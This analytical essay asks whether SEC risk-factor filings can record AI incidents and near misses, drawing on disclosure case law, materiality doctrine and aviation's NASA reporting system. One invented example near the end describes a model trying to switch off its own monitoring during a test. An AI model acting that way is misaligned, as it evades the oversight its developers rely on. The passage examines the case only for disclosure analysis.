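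The company might have a harmless reason for the edit. Item 105 requires concise discussion of material risks, and by 2029 a two-year-old scheduling failure may no longer matter to investors. But the company also has a legal reason to prefer the vaguer sentence. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, trained a language model to classify sentences in filings as fact or opinion, and applied it to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021. Companies that increased the amount of factual language in their risk factors earned higher share returns over the following weeks, but shareholders were also more likely to sue them. "212 operations at two Ohio hospitals" is a factual claim that a plaintiff can check. The 2029 version is also legally risky, because it presents something that has already happened as a possibility.

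None of the persistence studies measured how long a named event stays in a company's filings. To find out, someone would have to pick a set of known incidents, find the filings that first named them, and follow those sentences from year to year. Until then, the persistence of headings or phrases is poor evidence that mentions of specific events persist.

### Why does the archive matter more than the ratchet?

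A reader in 2030 can still open the scheduling company's report for 2027 on EDGAR. The company can't withdraw a filing because it regrets the wording. If it corrects one, it files an amendment and the original stays in the archive. The SEC can remove a filing in unusual cases, for example to protect someone's personal data, but not because a company wants people to forget an incident.

This makes the ratchet less important. If companies delete risk factors freely, a reader just has to check more of the earlier filings. The dated filings also show that the company named the event one year and chose not to name it the next. A company can edit a safety page on its own website without leaving such a record, unless someone saved the old version.

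The archive can show an event only if the company named it in at least one filing. If the scheduling company had used the 2029 sentence from the start, comparing its filings would not reveal the 212 operations.

Changes in wording also go unnoticed unless someone compares the filings. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it appears. They used the SEC's download logs to measure how often readers downloaded this year's report and last year's together. When more readers did so, changes in wording predicted later share prices less well. The difference was statistically significant for two of their four similarity measures, so this is only moderate evidence that comparing filings reveals the information sooner.

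Software can compare most filings. Lyle and colleagues discarded about 24% of the 10-Ks they downloaded because their program couldn't find the risk-factor section or couldn't separate the individual warnings.

The Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, has already made such a comparison for AI. *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025) compares the risk factors in S&P 500 companies' latest 10-Ks, filed by 1 May 2025, with those in their previous ones. The institute published the AI passages as marked-up extracts, with new text in green, removed text struck through in red, and unchanged text plain. Readers can see how a company changed a sentence without opening either filing. For the scheduling company, the 2028 extract would show "including 212 operations at two Ohio hospitals in March 2027" struck through in red.

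However, Greaves reports only findings about growth. For example, the number of companies that cited deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) as a risk rose from 16 to 40. This could mean that 24 companies added the warning and none dropped it, or that 30 added it and six dropped it. Greaves doesn't count the companies that removed or softened an AI warning, although anyone could start such a count from the red text. Two years of filings during a surge of interest in AI are also too few to test whether AI warnings last.

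### What would the SEC's proposals change?

EDGAR can only preserve what companies file, and the SEC wants them to file less. It invited comments on its planned reform of Regulation S-K until 13 April 2026 (JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*). In February, its chair, Paul Atkins, and another senior official argued that disclosure rules should be the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, based on what matters financially (Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026). In November the agency proposed cutting what companies must reveal about executive pay (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*), though that proposal doesn't concern risk factors.

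If the SEC did shorten the rules on risk factors, many companies would probably delete warnings that year because of the new rule, whether or not the dangers had passed. Anyone using the filings as a record would have to treat that year as a break in the series. A stricter focus on financial effects would also give companies a reason to drop old incidents that had cost them little, and near misses would be the easiest to drop. However, the 2020 amendments were also supposed to shorten these sections, and the average one grew by a page and a half.

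The SEC's proposal to exempt companies with a public float under $2 billion, and every newly public company for at least five years, from including risk factors in their annual reports would have a larger effect, because an exempt company could drop the entire section at once. Readers couldn't tell from the deletion whether the company thought any particular danger had ended. But according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026), a companion proposal would let companies of any size use shelf registration, in which a company registers securities in advance and sells them later. These offerings still need risk factors, and companies usually take them from the 10-K, so some exempt companies may find it easier to keep writing them every year.

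In May the SEC also proposed letting companies report half-yearly, which would leave fewer versions to compare. A single new report, Form 10-S, would replace the three 10-Qs (RegAlert, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). The quarterly updates can signal bad news. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* (2015) found that companies that updated their risk factors in a 10-Q later had worse unexpected earnings, and were more likely to suffer an extreme drop, than companies that did not.

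Short-lived warnings would be the most likely to go unrecorded under half-yearly reporting. Suppose an AI system causes harm in March, and the company fixes the fault and settles with the victims by July. Under quarterly reporting, if the harm materially changes the company's risks, it has to update its risk factors in the 10-Q it files in May. Even if it drops the warning in August, the May version stays on EDGAR. Under half-yearly reporting, its first regular report after the harm would come in August, when its managers might reasonably decide that the risk was no longer material. The warning would then never appear on EDGAR, so there would be no deletion to find.

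## When must a warning say that the harm has already happened?

A company must disclose that a harm has already happened if its warning would otherwise lead investors to think it hasn't, and if the truth would matter to them. A statement that something "could" happen may be literally true and still mislead. Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading omissions of this kind.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed with the Supreme Court in October 2024, gives everyday examples of warnings that do and don't mislead. An estate agent tells a buyer that a rise in crime could lower a house's value, but doesn't mention a recent wave of burglaries nearby. Someone whom the police arrested a week ago says that they could lose their job if arrested. Both statements are true, yet they mislead. But a promoter who says that rain would cancel next month's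 concert doesn't mislead anyone by not mentioning that it rained yesterday. Nobody would take the remark as a report on yesterday's weather, and that weather doesn't affect the concert.

An incident record has to show which harms have happened. If courts made companies change "could happen" to "has happened" after each failure, the filings would start to record events. The leading cases concern leaked data, not AI. Judges decided most of them at an early stage, when they assume the shareholders' allegations are true and ask whether those allegations would amount to fraud.

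### The Google+ bug

In the spring of 2018, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+. Since 2015, the bug had let outside app developers collect details that users had marked as private, including email addresses, birth dates and relationship status. Google fixed the bug but couldn't tell whether anyone had exploited it, because its logs went back only two weeks. From those two weeks of logs, Google estimated that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of users.

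That April, according to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. On 23 April, Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed its 10-Q. In it, Alphabet referred readers to the risk factors in its last 10-K, which warned that privacy concerns "could" damage its reputation, and said those risk factors had not changed materially. It repeated this in its July 10-Q. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, Alphabet's share price fell on three successive days, and Rhode Island sued on behalf of its employees' pension fund.

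A trial judge dismissed *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it. Judge Ikuta (2021) held that warning that a risk "could" or "may" occur can mislead investors when the company knows it has already occurred.

Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before it filed either report, that no user had been harmed, and that its revenue had kept growing. The court rejected all three defences. Google's business depended on trust, so fixing the code didn't undo three years of exposure, and the memo had described other weaknesses. An incident could also matter to investors even if it didn't immediately affect revenue.

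Anyone who has dealt with near misses would recognise these defences. In the Google+ case, an exposure with no known misuse still supported a fraud claim. But the lack of known misuse may be due more to Google's short logs than to outside developers' restraint. A company that kept equally short logs of what its AI agents did could also truthfully say that it knew of no harm.

Rhode Island had challenged twelve statements as misleading, and the court let that claim proceed for only the two in the 10-Qs. On earnings calls in the same months, Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred listeners to the same risk factors without adding that nothing had changed, and the court did not find those remarks misleading. It also dismissed the claims over executives' assurances about privacy, which it considered too vague to count as statements of fact.

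Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors need to cover only future risks. The Court declined to hear the case in 2022. In February 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle it, while denying wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether anyone at the company had meant to deceive investors.

### Cambridge Analytica

Alphabet had explicitly said that its risks hadn't changed. Facebook didn't say this in the 10-K at issue in the next case, so the shareholders had to argue that the filing's conditional wording was misleading by itself.

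In 2015 Facebook learned that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz to collect data on more than 30 million of its users. Only about 250,000 of them had taken the quiz, and most of the rest were their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook told the firm that it had broken the rules and got it to agree to delete the data, but in 2016 the firm's chief executive refused to certify that all the data had been deleted.

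In its 10-K filed in February 2017, Facebook warned that "improper access to or disclosure of" user data could harm its reputation and business, but didn't mention Cambridge Analytica. When newspapers reported the full story in March 2018, Facebook's share price fell by nearly 18% in a week, reducing its market value by more than $100 billion.

In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), two of the three judges held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook's warning was misleading. Facebook had presented improper access as purely hypothetical when it had already occurred, and doing so could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. The majority also refused to apply the safe harbour, because broad statements that no company can offer "absolute security" didn't address a problem that Facebook already knew about.

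The same section of the 10-K did disclose that hackers had attacked Facebook's systems in the past. The majority gave Facebook no credit for this, because Kogan had collected the data through an app that Facebook allowed on its platform, not by hacking. By the same reasoning, a company that admits its chatbot has given wrong answers should get no credit for disclosing that its software agent deleted a customer's files.

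Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warning as a statement about harm to Facebook's reputation and business, and said the shareholders hadn't shown that Facebook knew of any such harm in February 2017. He noted that the *Guardian* had reported the data harvesting in December 2015. The majority answered that Facebook had responded to the article by saying it was "carefully investigating", so investors still didn't know what it had found.

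The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal in June 2024 and heard argument on 6 November. Sixteen days later it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that the Court should not have taken it. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*).

The suit then returned to the trial court. In February 2026 the judge let claims over the original misuse of data in 2015 go ahead, but not claims over its continued misuse (MLex's *Meta must face narrowed claims in US securities litigation, judge rules* (2026)). In August the investors asked the judge to certify them as a class (MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026)). Almost ten years after Facebook filed that 10-K, no court has decided whether the company committed fraud.

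### Which part of a warning has to come true?

Most risk factors describe an event, such as misuse of data, and a consequence, usually harm to the business. Appeals courts disagree about how much of this must already have happened before it is misleading to say that it "could" happen. Facebook's lawyers counted three positions in their petition, which the Supreme Court's page for *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) sets out.

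The loosest standard comes from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. In 2015 it ruled on a suit against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. Yum had warned that food safety problems could hurt its profits, but eight batches of its chicken in China had allegedly already tested positive for drug and antibiotic residues. The court called risk disclosures "inherently prospective in nature" and thought investors were unlikely to infer anything from them about current operations.

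There is a practical case for this view. Other items in the 10-K cover past and present events, including lawsuits and cybersecurity, so investors can look there instead. If companies had to list every past occurrence of every risk, the risk-factor sections would also be even longer, and readers could easily miss the serious events. But the Department of Justice pointed out that the Sixth Circuit gave no reasons for its assumption about investors and allowed for exceptions. The opinion is also unpublished, so later courts don't have to follow it. Nasdaq's proposal to define risk factors as forward-looking only would bring the SEC's rules close to the Sixth Circuit's view.

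Facebook's lawyers placed six appeals courts in the middle: the First, Second, Third, Fifth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits. They said these courts require a company to disclose a past event if it knows that the event will harm the business. In 2017, for example, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit against Globus Medical, which makes spinal implants. Globus had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales, after it had already dropped one. The suit failed because the shareholders hadn't shown that sales were suffering when Globus gave the warning. The loss of a distributor didn't by itself make the warning false, because the warning was about the effect on sales.

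Some courts express this as a requirement that the harm be "virtually certain". The government objected that investors care about possible losses too. Most would want to know about a one-in-three chance of a very large loss.

According to Facebook's lawyers, the Ninth Circuit has the strictest rule and requires a company to disclose a past event even when it knows of no threat to its business. The government said the lawyers had misread the ruling, and the shareholders agreed that a company could leave out an event with no implications for its future. This narrower reading seems more accurate, since the majority described harm of unknown size, not an absence of harm. If so, the Ninth Circuit and the middle group differ mainly over how likely the damage has to be.

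The difference would still affect an incident record. When an AI system injures one person, the injury is rarely certain to damage a large company, so under the middle position the company could usually keep the warning hypothetical. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, while SpaceX, which also develops AI models, is based in Texas, in the Fifth Circuit. Shareholders have some choice about where to sue, but courts could still apply different tests to identical warnings from the two companies.

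### What has the SEC punished?

The SEC has for decades brought cases over warnings that present an existing problem as hypothetical, and it doesn't need to show that any shareholder lost money. In 2018 it fined the company formerly called Yahoo $35 million for warning only of possible future data breaches after hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case over Cambridge Analytica. That year Mylan, the maker of the EpiPen, paid $30 million in a case that also covered its accounting. Mylan had warned that the government might object to how it classified the device for Medicaid rebates, after officials had already told it the classification was wrong.

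In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program, and used it to reach the company's customers. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four of those customers. It found that each had misled investors about what happened to it. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
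|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions, in which attackers took gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had reached at least 145 shared files as well as emails | Attackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | Attackers had entered its network | Generic warnings about intrusions | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | What kind of code the attackers had taken, and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed | An account of the attack that left out both | $990,000 |

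White & Case's *Key Considerations for Updating 2024 Annual Report Risk Factors* quotes the SEC's complaint that companies had framed risks "hypothetically or generically" when they knew the risks had materialised. The complaint applied to Unisys and Check Point. Avaya and Mimecast did tell investors about the attack, but the SEC penalised them for incomplete accounts of it.

The SEC sued SolarWinds itself in 2023, alleging among other things that a filing had said a flaw in Orion "could potentially" let an attacker in, when attackers had already used the flaw at least three times. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' risk factors. He accepted that some of the wording was formulaic but found that the risk factors, "viewed in totality", told investors enough about the dangers. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

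Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already objected to this kind of enforcement. They called risk factors "inherently a disclosure of hypothetical events" and warned that, without restraint, the agency could find a violation in any company's filing. White & Case told clients in early 2026 that the current SEC seemed less likely to bring such cases and was concentrating on deliberate fraud in cybersecurity disclosures. The firm still advised against hypothetical wording because shareholders can sue even if the SEC does not, at least when the share price has fallen.

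### Does the rule reach warnings about AI?

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a company misled investors by describing an AI failure as hypothetical after it had happened. Investors are bringing more suits that involve AI, and some have survived early attempts to dismiss them, according to Alston & Bird's *Class Action & MDL Roundup* (2025). In many of these suits, however, investors complain instead that the company exaggerated what its AI could do.

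The rule isn't limited to data breaches, so it should apply to AI in principle. For AI products that injure people, the best guide may be an older case about a medicine. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. The company warned in a 10-Q that product liability claims could hurt its brand, without revealing that a user had already sued. The Ninth Circuit found in 2009 that this could mislead investors, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2011, although its own decision was about materiality.

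The rule is harder to apply to ordinary AI errors. People who use language models know that they sometimes get things wrong, so if a company says that its chatbot "may produce inaccurate results", few investors would conclude that it never has. A court could reasonably find that the warning misled nobody.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for software bugs in 2022. Twitter had warned that its products "may contain undetected software errors", and shareholders argued that this was misleading because a bug was already affecting one of its advertising products. The court upheld the dismissal of their suit, less than a year after the Alphabet ruling. Companies may therefore have the most freedom to use "may" when warning about the most common AI errors. The same wording would be harder to defend after a rare and serious event, such as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records.

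Shareholders would also have less official guidance to cite. In 2018 the SEC advised companies to mention past cybersecurity incidents where investors needed them for context, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that guidance when it decided that the Google+ bug could be material. The SEC has published nothing comparable for AI failures that don't involve a security breach.

### One failure, written three ways

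Suppose a company sells pharmacies an AI tool that copies doses from scanned prescriptions. Between January and March 2027, the tool misses the decimal point on 340 prescriptions. Pharmacists notice 331 of the errors in time. Nine patients take ten times the intended dose, and two of them need hospital treatment. The company could write its next risk factor in any of these ways:

- **Hypothetical:** "Our AI tools could make errors that harm patients and expose us to liability."
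- **Has occurred and may recur:** "Our AI tools have made errors that harmed patients, and they may do so again."
- **Dated event:** "Between January and March 2027, our prescription tool misread 340 doses. Pharmacists corrected 331 of them. Nine patients took the wrong dose and two needed hospital treatment."

If a company describes errors that have already happened as something that could happen, its warning adds only a topic to an incident record. If the errors matter to investors, the company also risks the kind of claim that Alphabet and Facebook faced.

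A reader learns from the second version that at least one incident occurred before the filing date and what kind of harm it caused. If the previous year's 10-K said "could", the first harm probably occurred between the two filings, although the company's lawyers may instead have revised an old warning after a court ruling. The sentence can't be used to count later incidents, because the company could leave it unchanged if the tool harmed forty more patients in 2028, and it would still be true. The sentence also leaves out the 331 near misses.

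The dated version could go straight into a record. Readers could match it with pharmacies' own reports and work out that 2.6% of the errors reached patients. They would also learn that pharmacists' checks stopped nearly all the errors, which might be the most useful fact for another company selling a similar tool.

In most cases, the second version would probably satisfy the courts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Tesla's warnings about production had hidden existing problems, because Tesla had acknowledged that it was already experiencing such challenges and didn't need to list each one. The dated version gives plaintiffs figures to check, and Avaya's settlement shows what can happen when a company understates a real event. A cautious lawyer would therefore change "could" to "have" without adding dates or figures.

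Even that change would help readers if companies made it consistently, because "could" would then suggest that nothing serious had happened. Suppose 100 companies warn about the same AI failure and 20 of them have had it. If all 100 write "could", the chance that any one of them has had the failure is 20%, as far as a reader can tell. If the rule leads 16 of the 20 to write "has", only 4 of the 84 companies still writing "could" have had the failure, so the chance for each of those 84 falls to about 5%.

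Companies can easily undo this benefit. After the Alphabet ruling, *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggested that companies add a disclaimer saying that a listed risk may already have materialised. If all 100 companies did so and kept the word "could", the reader's estimate for each company would return to 20%. A court might not let a general disclaimer excuse a company that had concealed a serious event, but the reader still couldn't tell which 20 companies had had the failure.

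## Does a near miss ever have to be disclosed?

A near miss sometimes has to be disclosed, but US securities law has no separate duty to report one. Item 105 covers material risks, so a company can describe the danger that a near miss exposed and leave out the near miss itself. It has to mention the event only if it is material and the company's other statements would mislead investors without it. Alphabet faced a fraud claim on that basis for not disclosing the Google+ bug, although nobody had shown that anyone misused the data.

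Materiality is usually the harder condition to meet. Courts judge it by how important an event is to the particular company's investors, so a near miss that is material at a small company can be immaterial at a large one.

### How do courts decide what is material?

The standard definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and wanted to buy all its assets. The two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the deal without telling them that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court held that the omission was material because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered it important.

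The Supreme Court thought that "might" set the bar too low. It feared that managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" to protect themselves. Its test requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have thought the missing fact important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but it doesn't have to change the shareholder's decision. TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors, so learning about the chairman's other job may not have added much. The Court left that question for a trial.

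Under this test, a near miss is less likely to be material if investors already expect similar ones. The first report that a company's AI agent nearly deleted a customer's records might change their view of the company, but the fiftieth probably wouldn't.

A near miss is also hard to assess because the harm hasn't happened. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar uncertainty in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger. In December 1978 it accepted a takeover offer from Combustion Engineering, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks can't be material until both sides agree on price and structure, because talks often collapse.

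The Court rejected that argument, quoting an appeals court's remark that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". It said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability against its likely magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". A small company's takeover can become material while it is still unlikely, because the company would cease to exist. The Court was discussing mergers and said it was not addressing other uncertain events. But it took the formula from a 1968 case about a mining company's promising drill results, so judges could reasonably apply it to accidents that haven't happened yet.

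An AI company might argue that describing a near miss would help attackers repeat it. In *Basic*, the Court treated reasons for secrecy as relevant to whether a company has a duty to speak, not to whether a fact is material. The Court also said that a false denial doesn't make a trivial fact material. If shareholders caught the company falsely denying that its model had ever failed a test, they would still have to show that the failure was material.

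### How much does the size of the company matter?

Anthropic began trading in November 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News (2026). The table uses invented losses to compare a company of that size with one worth $2 billion.

| Invented event | Expected loss at the $1.5 trillion company | Expected loss at the $2 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that costs $50 million | $50 million, or 0.0033% of its value | $50 million, or 2.5% of its value |
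| A near miss that implies a 1% chance of a $30 billion loss | $300 million, or 0.02% of its value | $20 million, or 1% of its value |

Relative to company size, the $50 million failure is 750 times as large for the smaller company as for the larger one. The smaller company would probably have to consider disclosing it, while the larger one could reasonably leave it out, even if both systems failed in the same way and hurt the same number of people. A record built from filings would then include only the smaller company's failure.

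The smaller company's expected loss from the near miss is only $20 million because its shareholders can't lose more than the $2 billion their shares are worth. The people harmed, their insurers or the government would bear the other $28 billion. Even so, a 1% chance of bankruptcy should interest investors, much as a possible takeover of a small company does.

At the larger company, even the full $30 billion would be only 2% of its value, and a large company's shares can move that much on an ordinary day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the shares opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. The rise added about $500 billion in a morning, more than 1,600 times the $300 million expected loss from the near miss. Although the danger hadn't changed, that expected loss fell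 from 0.02% of the company's value to about 0.015%.

Accountants often compare an error with a year's profit instead of market value, and a fast-growing company may have little profit. If the $1.5 trillion company earned $800 million in a year, the $50 million failure would be about 6% of its profit. Investors who had bought the shares for long-term growth might still not care.

The 1% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody observes the chance that a near miss would have ended badly. One engineer might put it at 0.1% and another at 5%, which would make the expected loss $30 million or $1.5 billion. Managers who preferred not to disclose could choose a low estimate without lying.

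Repeated near misses can add up to a material risk even if each one is small. If the larger company had one such near miss every week, and each had an independent 1% chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The expected loss over the year would be 52 × $300 million, or $15.6 billion, which is about 1% of the company's value. Investors would probably want to know about this risk, but managers would notice it only if someone counted the near misses and assessed them together.

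### When can a small sum still be material?

Percentages alone can't determine whether something is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a hypothetical company that overstated its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor called the error immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%, a common rule of thumb. The SEC's staff replied that 5% could serve as a first step but couldn't replace a full analysis.

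The staff listed circumstances that might make a small error material. The error might, for example, turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, affect the company's compliance with regulations or contracts, increase managers' pay, or conceal an unlawful transaction. An error in a small part of the business could matter more if managers had described that part as important to future profits. The staff also told companies to consider small errors together, and to take account of any significant share-price reaction they had reason to expect.

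The bulletin gives guidance on errors in financial statements, not on risk factors. In the text printed in the Federal Register (1999), the staff said it wasn't meant as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. But they based it on the Supreme Court's "total mix" test, which also applies to risk factors, so its reasoning is a fair guide there too. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts who spoke to an SEC advisory committee that year thought the bulletin had held up well.

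Several of these circumstances could apply to an AI near miss. A diagnostic tool that almost causes a death might turn out to breach the conditions of its regulatory approval, and losing the approval could end its sales. A near miss could also breach a contract with a government customer. In either case, the company might lose far more than it would have paid a victim.

A company that sells its models partly on their safety has more to lose from reputational damage. In a hypothetical case, $300 billion of the larger company's value comes from customers who chose it because they thought its models were safer. If news of the near miss drove away 5% of that business, the company would lose $15 billion, or 1% of its value. That is 50 times the $300 million expected loss from the accident itself. A rival that made no claims about safety might lose almost nothing from the same event.

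Materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact if the company had disclosed it, so it doesn't help the company much to object that it will lose those customers only if the news gets out. A low chance of discovery reduces a manager's incentive to disclose the fact, but doesn't make it less important. Some investors might not be alarmed, though, and might take a well-handled near miss as evidence that the safeguards work. A court would have to decide which reaction was more likely.

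### Harm to people who own no shares

The calculations so far include only the company's losses. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court described the 1934 Securities Exchange Act as a law to protect investors against the manipulation of share prices. Harm to anyone else normally matters under the materiality test only to the extent that the company bears the cost.

A company's expected loss, as a fraction of its value, is p × r × H / V, where p is the chance of the harm, H is its total cost to everyone, r is the share of that cost the company bears, and V is the company's value. In the $30 billion example, the company bore the whole cost, so r was 1. If it bore only a tenth of that cost, its expected loss would fall from 0.02% of its value to 0.002%, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

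Three invented cases show how differently this can work out.

In the first case, a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user ends up in hospital. The company settles for $10 million. r is close to 1 because there is one identifiable victim with a strong claim. But $10 million is only 0.0007% of the larger company's value, compared with 0.5% of the smaller one's. The larger company would be more likely to have to disclose if similar reports accumulated and threatened the product. The best precedent is *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court's decision about the cold remedy Zicam. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Court rejected the idea that reports of harm are material only when they are statistically significant. A company therefore can't dismiss a handful of chatbot injuries just because the sample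 is small. But Zicam accounted for about 70% of Matrixx's sales, so reports that threatened the product also threatened the company. If a chatbot brought in 1% of a company's revenue, the evidence of harm would have to be much stronger before the company had to disclose it.

If the user had asked a pharmacist before taking the dose, the chatbot's error would have been a near miss. The company would have paid nothing and might never have learned of it.

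In the second case, a model tries to switch off its own monitoring during an internal test, and engineers notice and stop it. The case is invented, though AI developers reported real misbehaviour in tests in 2026. Nothing leaves the laboratory and no outsider is harmed, so H is zero for the event itself, which matters for what it suggests about the model's future behaviour. Investors expect tests to find faults, so one more may add little to the total mix of information. The fault could become material if it forced the company to postpone its main product. The company could then announce the delay and attribute it to "further testing" without saying what the model did, unless that omission made the announcement misleading.

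In discussing mergers, the Supreme Court said that courts should assess how probable a merger was by looking for signs of interest at the highest corporate levels, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. A judge might look for similar signs in this case. If the company's directors held an emergency meeting about the test, shareholders could use the minutes to argue that it mattered, but there would be no minutes if the engineers fixed the fault without telling anyone senior. A company that takes near misses seriously may therefore create more evidence against itself than one that ignores them.

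The third case is an AI tutor that slightly slows the reading progress of 10 million children. If the harm to each child is worth $100, the total is $1 billion, a hundred times the settlement over the chatbot. But few parents would notice, fewer could prove that the tutor was responsible, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $100. If one family in a thousand recovered its loss, r would be 0.001 and the company would pay $1 million, which is only 0.05% of the smaller company's value. A class action or a regulator could raise r by combining the claims. If the company had to pay the full $1 billion, the smaller company would lose half its value and the larger one would lose 0.07%.

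This slow harm is the largest of the three and the least likely to appear in a filing. It also has no specific date, so even a company that wanted to disclose it might not know when. Filings are better suited to sudden harms with a few identifiable victims, especially when a small company causes them.

### A system built for near misses

Aviation has a reporting system that doesn't depend on whether an incident matters to investors. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

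The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA recognised people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. So it asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

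Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others voluntarily send reports to ASRS. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. They combine reports about the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroy the originals. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert whoever is able to fix it, but ASRS can't order a fix. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

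The protection from punishment is limited. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out four conditions under which someone who broke a rule will avoid a fine or a suspended licence:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA hadn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

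The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the event from another source. But it can't use the report itself as evidence unless the report involves a crime or an accident. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with names attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. To keep the operator neutral, NASA bars ASRS staff from ongoing employment with the FAA or the airlines.

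Public filings lack all three protections. A risk factor identifies the company to everyone, including its customers and competitors. Shareholders can quote it in a lawsuit, so an honest account of a near miss can hurt the company that wrote it. The company's managers and lawyers decide what to include, without a neutral analyst to question the engineers. NASA has noted that ASRS reports come from individuals and not business entities, whereas an engineer at an AI company can't add a paragraph to its 10-K.

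ASRS has no materiality threshold either. NASA accepts reports of events that seem insignificant, because an analyst may later find a pattern in them. A bad landing chart at one airport would not be material to a large airline's shareholders, even though it could cause a crash that kills everyone on board.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, and it now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Aviation and AI aren't directly comparable, but these numbers suggest that near misses can be very common in an industry whose companies would rarely need to mention them to investors.

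The number of reports can change for reasons other than danger. It has grown about 25-fold since the 1970s, though flying hasn't become 25 times as dangerous. Airlines can now send copies of reports from their own internal systems, which makes reporting easier. The total fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. When reports to its own programme fell during 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation warned in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that people might simply be reporting less.

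ASRS has weaknesses that filings don't share. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that staff don't verify the reports, whereas the SEC or shareholders can sue a company that lies in a filing. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database that the public can search, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Because analysts remove identifying details, nobody can use ASRS to find out which airline has the most near misses.

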